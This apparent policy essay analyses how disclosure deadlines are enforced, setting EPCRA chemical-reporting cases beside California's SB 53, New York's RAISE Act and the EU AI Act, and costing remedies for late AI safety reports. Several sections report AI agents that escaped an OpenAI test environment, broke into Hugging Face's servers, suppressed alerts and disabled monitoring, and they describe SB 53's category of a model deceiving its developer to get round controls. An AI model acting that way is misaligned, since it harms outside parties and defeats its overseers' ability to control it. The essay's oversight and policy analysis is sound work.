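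EPCRA is also a public disclosure law, so neighbours of a plant that has never reported can still reasonably claim an injury. Neighbours who received the report late would probably have to show how the delay harmed them. A family that bought the house next door before learning about the chemicals could show this. But under *Steel Co.* even that family could not sue for penalties after the company had filed, unless another violation was likely.

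### What the EPA collects

The government can still seek penalties for a violation that is over. The EPA can impose them through its own proceedings without going to court, as the appeals court opinion in Environmental Law Reporter (1995) notes. The maximum penalty listed in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, has risen with inflation to $71,545 per violation.

Actual penalties are far smaller than daily charges would allow. The following cases, from 2025 and fiscal 2026, come from an EPA announcement, HazMat Nation's *EPA Fines 4 Companies Over Chemical Reporting*, and copies of EPA records in AI Analytics' *Mannington Mills, Inc* and AI Analytics' *Cleanslate Group, LLC*:

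| Company | Chemicals not reported on time | Years | Penalty | Penalty per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey Galvanizing and Tinning Works | Nickel | 3 | $63,800 | $21,300 |
| US Polychemical | Glycol ethers and nonylphenol ethoxylates | 3 | $39,800 | $13,300 |
| Mannington Mills | Zinc compounds | 2 | $50,200 | $25,100 |
| Cleanslate Group | Nonylphenol ethoxylates | 3 | $67,100 | $22,400 |

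Each company paid less in total than the maximum penalty for one violation on one day. Even so, the penalties exceed what a company saves by not reporting. Roblan and Sage cite an estimate of 74 hours for a company's first toxic release report and about 52 hours for each later one. Three years of reports on one chemical would take about 178 hours, or about $10,700 of work at $60 an hour. If the EPA catches a company that didn't report, the company must still do that work and also pay a penalty. With a penalty of $67,100, not reporting saves money on average only if the chance of being caught is below about 14%.

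That chance may well have been lower in the 1990s. The government's brief cites a 1991 finding that about 10,000 facilities, a third of those required to file release reports, had not filed them. The EPA had about 20 employees to enforce the whole act. They could not find violators just by comparing a list of companies with a list of reports, because the duty to report depends on how much of a chemical a plant uses, and often only the company knows that.

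The EPA has obtained more money under the Toxic Substances Control Act, which covers reports on chemical production. In June, the EPA (2026) announced that the agribusiness company Wilbur-Ellis had agreed to pay $630,737 for failing to report properly. The chemical company BASF agreed to pay $700,000, according to BIC Magazine's *EPA has finalized settlement with BASF*.

### State courts and a share of the penalty

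The standing rules in these cases come from Article III of the US Constitution, which limits federal courts. They have "no direct application" in state courts, according to Chan Robles' *Substantial Interest*, a copy of a constitutional commentary. This doesn't help EPCRA plaintiffs, who have to sue in federal court, but it matters for disclosure duties in state law. Businesses expect plaintiffs to bring such cases in state courts, and a paper on *TransUnion* by the Institute for Legal Reform (2022), a business group, includes a chapter on fighting them there.

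California's constitution has no equivalent of the Article III limit, so standing there depends mainly on what the legislature has allowed. If a statute doesn't clearly give uninjured people a right to sue, the courts may require a concrete injury. In *Limon v. Circle K Stores* (2022), a California appeals court rejected a job applicant's suit over the wording of a background check form because the applicant had suffered no harm from it. In *Chai v. Velocity Investments* (2025), another appeals court let a consumer sue a debt buyer over a defective notice without proof of harm, because the statute offered a fixed sum to anyone whose rights the company violated. California courts would take the same approach to a private suit over a late AI report, if the legislature allowed one.

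California's legislature can also let people seek penalties on the state's behalf. In *Kim v. Reins International California* (2020), the California Supreme Court held that a worker could continue a suit for labour law penalties after settling his own claims. This is almost the reverse of *Steel Co.*, because repairing the plaintiff's injury did not end the case.

California's Proposition 65 goes further and pays people to enforce a disclosure duty. It requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm. Anyone can sue in the public interest after giving 60 days' notice, and a successful plaintiff keeps a quarter of the civil penalty. Businesses have long complained that this payment encourages lawyers to sue over trivial violations.

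Hecker proposed a similar reward for EPCRA. Scalia had acknowledged that penalties might count as redress if they were payable to the plaintiff, and Hecker thought that even a tiny percentage of the penalty would give plaintiffs standing in federal court. He also suggested letting plaintiffs recover what they spent on investigation before suing, or letting judges spend part of the penalty on environmental projects near the plant. Congress has not given EPCRA plaintiffs a share, and the EPA still states in its guidance that any penalty in a citizen suit must go to the Treasury.

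## What frontier AI laws do about a late report

EPCRA lets any member of the public sue over a missing chemical report. Under California's SB 53, only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation and apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union can impose much larger fines and order a company to withdraw a model, but its code of practice lets companies deliver a safety report about three weeks late. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a cyberattack by the company's AI agents, and the complaint's title page cites two older laws, not SB 53.

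### Who must publish what, and when

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, also exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, lists these deadlines:

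| Document | Who owes it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Every frontier developer | Before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model |
| Risk summaries within that report | Large developers | The same |
| Changes to the developer's published safety framework | Large developers | 30 days after a material change |
| Summary of risks from internal use, sent to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses |
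| Report of a critical safety incident, sent to the same office | Every frontier developer | 15 days after discovery |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The basic transparency report is easy to write. It lists the developer's website and contact details, the model's release date, languages and types of output, and its intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Catastrophic risk means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A system card, the technical document that many companies publish with a new model, satisfies the duty if it contains the required information.

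SB 53 doesn't set a standard for how thorough risk assessments must be, so a company can meet the deadline with a thin report. Large developers also write their own criteria for when a modified model needs a new report. A company that releases a stronger version every few weeks therefore has some influence over how often the deadline applies.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires a transparency report by the time of deployment, but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois has passed a similar law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) credits SB 53 with inspiring the other two.

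The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Providers must publish a summary of their training data and keep technical documentation for regulators. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The act doesn't require a public safety report on launch day. The closest equivalent is in the voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign and use to show that they comply with the act. Signatories promise to give the European Commission's AI Office a full safety report on each of these models by the time they place it on the EU market. The public may get a summary, but only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

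### The penalties for being late

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties available from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |
| Who risks a fine | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
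| Who can seek or impose it | The attorney general | The attorney general | The European Commission |

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* shows that California's whole penalty section is two sentences long. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to a maximum of $1 million. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million and required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature lowered the maximum and removed the audit requirement to address opponents' objections.

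The section sets no daily fine and gives nobody the power to suspend or withdraw a model. It also has no cure period, and in that respect it is stricter than the rules for clinical trials. A large developer that publishes its report two days after launch has broken the law, even if it publishes before anyone complains. By contrast, Texas's general AI law, which took effect on the same day as SB 53 and covers other duties, requires the attorney general to give a company notice and 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

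In the EU, the Commission has had full powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model and require the provider to comply with the AI Act. It can also tell a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it, up to a maximum of €600 million for a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion. The act has no separate daily fine, but the Commission must consider how long a violation lasted when it sets the amount. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

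The Commission is unlikely to withdraw a model just because a report is late. It has to act proportionately, and before requiring any measure it can start a "structured dialogue" with the provider and accept binding commitments instead. The power to withdraw a model is more useful when a provider keeps refusing to supply a report, because without the report the Commission can't judge whether the model is safe to leave on the market. Outsiders have little influence over that decision. Companies that build products on a model can complain to the AI Office, and a panel of scientists can alert it to a risk, but neither can impose a fine.

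### Fifteen extra working days

The EU code lets a signatory company deliver its model report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. The company must also promptly send an interim report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable and how the model changes the wider risk landscape. The full account of the tests and safeguards can come later.

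Unlike a cure period, this rule gives the company extra time only if it first submits an interim report. The report gives the AI Office the company's main conclusion while the office waits for the evidence. The extra time is useful because developers often test a model until just before launch. However, a company can still sell a model for three weeks before the AI Office can check how the company reached its conclusion.

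The code is voluntary, so missing its deadline does not automatically violate the act. A company that hasn't signed has to show in some other way that it meets the act's requirements. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains this deadline.

### Developers that SB 53 doesn't penalize

SB 53 requires every frontier developer in California to publish a transparency report and report critical incidents, but its penalty section covers only large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A start-up with less revenue could raise several billion dollars from investors, train a model above the computing threshold and release it without any report. It would be breaking SB 53 but would not risk a penalty under it.

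The legislature probably meant to be lenient towards smaller companies. It raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and required only a much shorter report from developers below it. A lighter duty is easy to defend, but there is less reason to have no penalty for breaking it, especially when the report takes so little work. Revenue is also a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, because a new company can have a powerful model before it has many customers.

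The gap may matter less in practice than the laws' text suggests, because few companies can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations, and those that can tend to reach $500 million in revenue quickly if the model sells. But the threshold is based on revenue in the previous calendar year, so a company could pass it in February and remain exempt from the penalty until the following January, a period that might include its first major release.

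### Is one late report one violation?

SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation but doesn't define a violation. If each late day counted as a separate violation, a report 30 days late could bring a penalty of up to $30 million.

The argument that each day of delay is a separate violation is unlikely to succeed. When legislators want a daily penalty, they normally write one, as Congress did in EPCRA. California's legislature instead tied the amount to severity, and a court can treat a long delay as more severe without counting each day. If one late report is one violation, the maximum penalty is the same after 30 days as after 300.

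The attorney general could still obtain a higher total penalty in some cases. A company that releases three frontier models without reports has arguably committed three violations. A large developer must also comply with its own safety framework. If the framework promises a safety report at launch, a late report breaks both the promise and the publication rule, and the maximum could be $2 million.

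A developer might argue that it hasn't failed to publish a report if the report eventually appears. The Steel Company's lawyers made a similar argument about overdue chemical forms, and the Supreme Court never decided whether they were right. The argument looks weak under SB 53, because the law requires publication before or at deployment. If any later date were acceptable, the deadline would have no effect.

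### Could a court order a developer to publish?

SB 53's penalty section doesn't mention injunctions, but courts might be able to issue them under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Under the "unlawful" part, a plaintiff can base a UCL claim on a violation of another statute. The attorney general could therefore argue that releasing a model without its transparency report is an unlawful business practice.

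A developer would reply that the legislature chose its remedy when it wrote SB 53. It allowed fines only against large companies and left enforcement to one official. Using the UCL to add an injunction, or to reach smaller companies, would undo that choice.

The attorney general has the better argument. The California Supreme Court held in *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999) that another statute blocks a UCL claim only if it actually bars the claim or clearly permits the conduct. SB 53 restricts who can recover "a civil penalty described in this section", which is narrower than a ban on other remedies, and it doesn't permit smaller developers to skip the report. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the same court allowed customers to base a UCL claim on a federal banking law even though Congress had repealed their right to sue directly under that law.

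The UCL would also let more people sue. Local prosecutors can use it to seek injunctions and fines of up to $2,500 per violation. But a private plaintiff has to show that they lost money or property because of the violation, and very few people could show that about a late safety report.

An injunction might be easier to get in this situation than in the environmental cases. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the California Supreme Court held that when a government seeks to stop a violation of a law that provides for injunctions, and will probably win, courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The developer can overcome the presumption by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm. An order to publish a report wouldn't cause such harm, but an order to switch off a product that millions of people use might. A judge would therefore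 probably order publication and leave the model running.

Timing is the main difficulty, because an injunction is hard to get once the late report is public, as in *Rondeau*. The attorney general would need to sue within days of the launch, and the company could still publish the report before the hearing.

### Three late reports in 2025

Before SB 53, American developers published safety documents voluntarily. Several had promised governments that they would be open about their models' risks, but no US law set a deadline. Three releases in 2025 show how long the delays were:

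| Model | Release | Safety information | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | Short model card on 16 April | 22 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | Test results on a web page on 14 May, but no system card | 30 days |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | Model card on 20 August | 42 days |

Google published its model card after press reports that it was missing. The company said that the March release was experimental and that it published model cards when a model became generally available. Critics said the card was too brief for readers to assess the model's risks, and Google released a longer version later in April. In August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking a commitment it made at an international AI summit in Seoul.

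OpenAI decided not to write a system card for GPT-4.1 because it didn't consider the model a frontier model. When it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, it posted some test results and opened a new web page for safety evaluations. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI in July for releasing Grok 4 without documentation. The criticism may have prompted xAI's model card, but the company could also have been planning one already.

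Google's explanation is weaker under SB 53, which defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party. The only relevant exception is for access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. Google could have claimed that exception in the first days, but less convincingly once it opened the model to all users of its Gemini app, which it did within a week.

OpenAI's explanation would be harder to check. SB 53 covers models based on how much computing power the developer used, not whether the developer thinks the model is at the frontier. Developers rarely publish that number, so if a model comes out without a report, outsiders often can't tell whether the company broke the law or the model was below the threshold.

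All three delays were also longer than the 15 business days the EU allows. Google took 16 business days and xAI took 30. None of the three releases fell under the code, which came out on 10 July 2025.

### Accusations since SB 53 took effect

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 concerned a company's compliance with its own safety framework, rather than a late report. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity, and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on its own aims. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if a model could also work independently for long periods,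 but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office declined to confirm or deny an investigation.

This kind of violation is much harder to prove than a missed deadline, because deciding whether a company followed its framework requires knowing what it did internally. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stricter AI rules, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. That is a serious weakness for the framework rules but a smaller one for transparency reports, which are public.

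The closest thing to a disputed deadline came in July 2026, when AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state concluded the attack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, so the 15-day deadline never applied.

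The definition of a critical safety incident explains why. It covers four situations:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

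The attack injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. An earlier draft of the bill covered more incidents, but legislators narrowed some categories to events that cause harm. Under those categories, a developer can lose control of hundreds of agents and owe no report, even though officials would want to study such a near miss. The EU code is broader and requires an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

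Even if SB 53 had covered the attack, the 15 days would have started only when OpenAI discovered it. The company says it learned from Hugging Face, days after the attack, that it had lost control. A developer with poor monitoring therefore gets a later deadline than one that watches its models closely.

A missed deadline for reporting an incident may also stay secret. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymous totals, starting in 2027. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. That could fall under the fourth category, depending on how much it increased catastrophic risk. If OpenAI had to report it, perhaps only the company and the state know whether it did so on time.

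### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack that lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents running on experimental models. It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

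The complaint's title page cites two laws, the UCL and a section of the Civil Code that allows public officials to stop a public nuisance. Barmann (2026) identifies the same two grounds in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. Neither the title page nor the introductory allegations cite SB 53, so the state doesn't appear to be seeking that law's penalties. A UCL claim could still rely on an SB 53 violation as an unlawful act. The state accuses OpenAI of breaking its internal policies, and if these included its published safety framework, the same conduct could violate SB 53.

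SB 53 did not fit the main allegations well. OpenAI was still testing the models and hadn't released them, so it didn't yet have to publish a transparency report. The state had also decided that the attack was not a reportable incident. Misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk could violate SB 53, but the law exempts statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

The older laws also offer stronger remedies. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. SB 53's penalty section provides for neither. The UCL's maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, so 400 violations could match SB 53's $1 million. California courts can find many violations in a single case about misleading statements. In 2022 an appeals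 court approved a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations.

The claim for profits may be harder to win. California's attorney general has been able to seek disgorgement in UCL cases since 2024, but the state will have to show what OpenAI gained from unsafe testing, and the experimental models had no customers yet. The state could argue that OpenAI saved money on security or released later products sooner, but either gain would be difficult to estimate, like the saving in Elon Musk's case.

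According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem and had published technical and independent reports. He also objected that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

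The suit gives other developers a reason to take safety more seriously, but it does little to make them publish on time. Bonta acted after a highly visible attack on another company. An office with limited staff has much less reason to sue over a transparency report that is three weeks late and causes no obvious harm. The UCL claim also depends partly on what OpenAI told the public, so a company might conclude that publishing less about its safeguards would leave it with fewer statements to defend. Mandatory reports are useful partly because they remove that option.

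### Federal efforts to override state laws

Congress can override state AI laws but has not done so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In an executive order that December, President Trump told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft a federal law to replace many of them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 remains in force unless Congress overrides it or a court blocks it.

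According to Barmann, a comprehensive AI bill supported by OpenAI and Anthropic was before Congress but had not passed by mid-November 2026. AI companies have reason to want a federal law because three states with slightly different deadlines require three sets of procedures. Their critics worry that a national law would replace state rules with weaker ones. ARI argues that even SB 53 is too weak to become the national standard.

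SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate federal laws or guidance that developers can follow instead of the state's procedure for reporting incidents. This could reduce duplicate reporting while still letting California penalize a company that misses the federal deadline.

If Congress overrode state laws, the effect on California's case against OpenAI would depend on the federal law's wording. A law that displaced only state rules written for AI would end SB 53's reporting duties but might leave the UCL and public nuisance law intact. California could then still sue after an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but developers would not have to publish a transparency report at launch unless the federal law required one.

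## Which remedies could make AI disclosure deadlines hold

SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million equals about eight minutes of revenue for Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers. To make a late safety report unprofitable, a legislature would need a much larger penalty, a much higher chance of enforcement, or a rule that stops the release until the report is on file. The most promising combination is probably a public filing before release, backed by a daily fine that rises with the developer's revenue, though no remedy can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

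### What a day's head start is worth

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That is about $185 million a day, or $128,000 a minute.

Revenue overstates what a developer gains by releasing a model early. Most customers were already paying for older models and would have kept paying, and some new customers would have signed up a few weeks later anyway. Serving customers also costs money. Anthropic's operating expenses for the quarter were $17.5 billion, more than its revenue. Even excluding stock-based pay and the cost of matching employees' donations, its operating margin was only 15%. But an early release can also win customers who would otherwise have chosen a competitor and who then stay for years.

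If R is the developer's daily revenue, s the share by which the new model raises it, and m the part of that extra revenue left after costs, the gain from each day of early release is R × s × m. With a chance p of having to pay, delay stops paying when the daily penalty f satisfies

f > R × s × m / p

Anthropic does not publish s or m for individual models, so the percentages below are assumptions:

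| Case | Extra revenue from the model | Left after costs | Gain per day | Daily penalty needed at a 30% chance | Daily penalty needed at an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 15% | $1.4 million | $4.6 million | $1.7 million |
| Middle | 10% | 30% | $5.6 million | $18.5 million | $6.9 million |
| High | 20% | 50% | $18.5 million | $61.7 million | $23.1 million |

The 30% chance comes from the first section's example. Even in the low case, the penalty needed for one day is more than four times what SB 53 allows for the whole violation. But the high estimate is 13 times the low one, so any fixed dollar amount a legislature writes into a statute will probably be wrong.

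### One late report under eight remedies

Suppose a developer of Anthropic's size publishes a new model's transparency report 21 days after offering the model online, about as late as Google was with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the middle case, the model brings in $389 million of extra revenue during those 21 days, and the developer keeps $117 million of it. At a 30% chance of enforcement, the developer's expected fine under SB 53 is $300,000.

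The table shows what eight possible remedies would do. Their terms, such as the 15-day wait and the 12% fine, are examples and do not come from any bill.

| Remedy | Who has to act | When it takes effect | Result for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing 15 days before release | Nobody, if the developer obeys | Before release | No early sales |
| Court order suspending access | Attorney general and a judge | Perhaps day 12 | Loses 9 days' gain, or $50 million |
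| Daily fine of 12% of revenue | Attorney general and a judge | Often years later | Pays $466 million |
| Recovery of revenue earned before publication | Attorney general and a judge | Often years later | Pays $389 million |
| Refunds for business customers | Customers | Next bill | Pays up to $311 million, if businesses provide 80% of the revenue |
| Public register with a 3-day cure period | Regulator, routinely | The next day | Bad publicity |
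| Private suits for the daily fine | Any member of the public | After a short notice | Pays the same fine, with a higher chance |
| Loss of new government contracts for a year | Purchasing officials, routinely | Next contract | Loses about $135 million of profit, if it sells to governments |

### Filing before release

An AI law could forbid a release until the developer has filed its report and a fixed period has passed, much as securities law does for share sales. In the example, the developer would finish the report on day 21 and release the model on day 36. It would gain nothing from being late, and no official would have to bring a case.

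The wait also delays developers that finish their reports on time. Fifteen days would cost $83 million in the example, unless the developer could use them for final testing. The wait also delays benefits to the public. For instance, a model that finds flaws in software is most useful to defenders before attackers have a similar one. A legislature could reduce this loss by letting selected security teams use the model during the wait. It could also shorten the wait to three days, which would cost about $17 million. Three days is too short for outsiders to check a long report, but large customers could read it before they buy.

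A strict deadline encourages thin reports, since a developer could start the waiting period by filing two pages. The SEC addresses this by checking filings for completeness. An AI regulator could do the same against a short list of required facts, such as which tests were run, when, by whom and with what results. If the regulator has few staff, the waiting period should keep running unless the regulator objects. Some poor reports would get through, but a backlog of unread reports would not block new models.

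Several proposals would let officials stop a release if the model is dangerous, rather than if a document is missing. A Senate draft from September 2026 would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act prohibited releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", as the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) notes. Either rule requires officials to judge the model itself, which takes expertise and invites long disputes, whereas a filing rule requires them only to check that a document exists.

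That difference may make a filing rule more acceptable to people who distrust AI regulation. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The law firm Akerman compares Illinois's AI law to securities law because both require disclosure and leave the judgment to the public. The comparison omits the strongest part of securities law, the ban on selling securities until the document is on file.

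A filing rule still needs a penalty to enforce it. Sellers of compounded weight-loss drugs also needed approval before selling them, and many ignored the requirement.

### Suspending access until the report appears

A court could order the developer to take the model offline until it publishes. Suppose the attorney general notices the missing report on day 2, sues on day 5 and wins an order on day 12. The developer then loses the gain from the last nine days, about $50 million, but keeps $67 million from the first twelve. Delay would therefore be profitable even if the order were certain. The developer could also avoid the order by publishing the day before the hearing.

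A suspension would hurt customers who had built products on the model, although they had done nothing wrong. The Institute for Progress' *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop* (2026) gives a similar example from environmental law. In February 2019, a new power line across Virginia's James River began supplying 600,000 people. Three days later, an appeals court found that the Army Corps of Engineers had not properly studied the line's effects and cancelled the permit. Environmental groups argued that the towers had to come down, but another judge let the line keep running while the Corps studied the effects further.

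The institute, which favours faster permitting, suggests letting a project continue if its sponsor posts a bond to cover any later repairs. Similarly, a court in an AI disclosure case could let a developer keep its model online if it deposits a set amount for each day the report is missing. The court would hold the money until it decided the case. This would impose an immediate cost on the developer without interrupting service for customers.

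The institute also proposes a presumption against granting an emergency order when opponents wait more than 30 days to request it. That limit would rarely matter for AI, because two of the three late reports from 2025 appeared within 30 days. An attorney general would have to act within the first week.

Suspension is more useful against a developer that still has not published its report after two or three months. By then, the report is effectively missing rather than late, and there has been time for a hearing and for customers to prepare.

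A bipartisan House bill would require developers to build a way to shut down their models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. The bill's sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants to prevent AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, so a late report would hardly qualify as such an emergency.

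### A daily fine tied to revenue

A fine of 12% of daily revenue would cost the developer in the example $22.2 million for each late day and $466 million in total. Even with a 30% chance of enforcement, the expected fine is $140 million, more than the $117 million gain. Each further late day would also increase the fine, and SB 53 does not guarantee such an increase.

Legislators have considered larger penalties than those now in force. The original RAISE Act allowed New York's attorney general to seek penalties of $10 million to $30 million, according to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier objected that these might be too small for large companies and too large for small ones. He was right about large companies, at least for late reports, because a 30% chance of a $30 million fine costs a company only $9 million on average.

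California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have set penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $500 million, the first penalty could have reached $50 million. However, the bill reserved these penalties mainly for violations that caused harm or threatened public safety, so a late document alone would seldom have qualified.

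A daily fine based on revenue is better than a fixed one, but it still fits some companies badly. Alphabet takes in more than $1 billion a day, mostly from advertising, so a fine of 12% of its total daily revenue would exceed $120 million a day. A start-up with no revenue would owe nothing. A legislature could count only revenue from AI products and set a minimum fine based on training costs. Companies would then argue about which products count, but those arguments would be about the size of the fine, not whether the report was late.

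### Jury trials and agency fines

A regulator could act faster if it could impose the fine itself. The Supreme Court limited that option for federal agencies in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), which held that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury trial before paying a civil penalty. The SEC's own officials had been deciding such cases.

The Supreme Court allowed a slower method on 4 June 2026, by eight votes to one. The case concerned Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fines against phone companies over customers' location data, including $57 million for AT&T. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the fines were lawful because the companies did not have to pay them yet. If a company refuses to pay, the Justice Department has five years to sue and must prove the whole case to a jury, which gives no weight to the agency's findings.

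An AI agency with the same powers could publish a proposed fine within days, but the developer could keep its money for years. No interest accrues on an unpaid FCC fine. Discounted at 4% a year, $466 million paid five years late is worth about $383 million today. At a 30% chance of enforcement, the expected cost is $115 million, just below the developer's gain, so the 12% fine would no longer be quite enough.

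The research service points out that the Justice Department might also decline to sue, because it has its own priorities. Congress could let the agency bring its own lawsuits. The trial could be short, because a jury would often decide only whether the report appeared by the deadline. Under *Tull v. United States* (1987), a judge can then set the amount of the penalty.

These limits matter less for SB 53, because California's attorney general already has to go to court. The federal right to a civil jury doesn't apply in state courts. The California Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020) that the state's constitution gives no jury right when the government seeks penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, but it is unsettled whether the same applies to SB 53.

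### Taking back revenue

A court could instead order the developer to give up what it earned from the model before publishing the report. Taking only the profit would not be enough, for the reason given in the first section, but taking all the extra revenue works better. The developer expects to lose p × revenue and to gain m × revenue, so delay stops paying when

p > m

The chance of enforcement has to exceed the profit margin on the extra sales. At a 30% chance and a 30% margin, the developer in the example breaks even. The main advantage of this design is that the legislature does not need to guess the developer's gain in advance.

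But the court has to decide which revenue came from the new model. A subscription usually covers several models, and many users switch to the new one without paying more. The parties could argue about this at length, as the SEC and Elon Musk did about Twitter's share price.

Disgorgement is limited to net profits, so recovering revenue would require a new statute. As a partial precedent, Congress gave the SEC express authority to seek disgorgement in 2021, according to Mondaq, but did not let it take more than the profit. An order for all the revenue would look like punishment and would probably restore the defendant's right to a jury trial.

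### Refunds for business customers

Refunds could have much the same effect without a regulator. The law could entitle business customers to reclaim any fees they paid for a new model during the period before its report was published. Google's staff would have had to give up valuable shares to get their money back, but a business that has already used an AI service has nothing to return, so nearly every customer would want the refund.

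Small customers might not bother to claim, but the law could require an automatic credit on the next bill. A credit for part of the price would be enough. If businesses provide 80% of the extra revenue, they pay $311 million over the 21 days, and a 40% credit would cost the developer about $124 million, slightly more than its gain. The credit also grows with each late day, unlike the refund right in securities law.

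Automatic credits depend on the developer admitting that its report was late. A developer that denied it had a duty to publish would pay nothing until a customer sued, and many business contracts require private arbitration. Customers would also receive money for a delay that may not have harmed them, which is easier to justify for a 40% credit on three weeks' charges than for a full refund.

### A public register

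Outsiders have to work out whether a model needed a report and when the report appeared. A public register could list every frontier model with its release date, the date of its report and the number of days between them. It should also show whether the developer says the model crossed the computing threshold. That would help in cases like GPT-4.1, where the developer denies that the model is at the frontier.

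New York's registration programme for frontier developers is a possible starting point. It requires them to give the state corporate information, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The state's Department of Financial Services can also consider additional reporting or publication requirements, according to the same group's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, so it might be able to add report dates without a new law.

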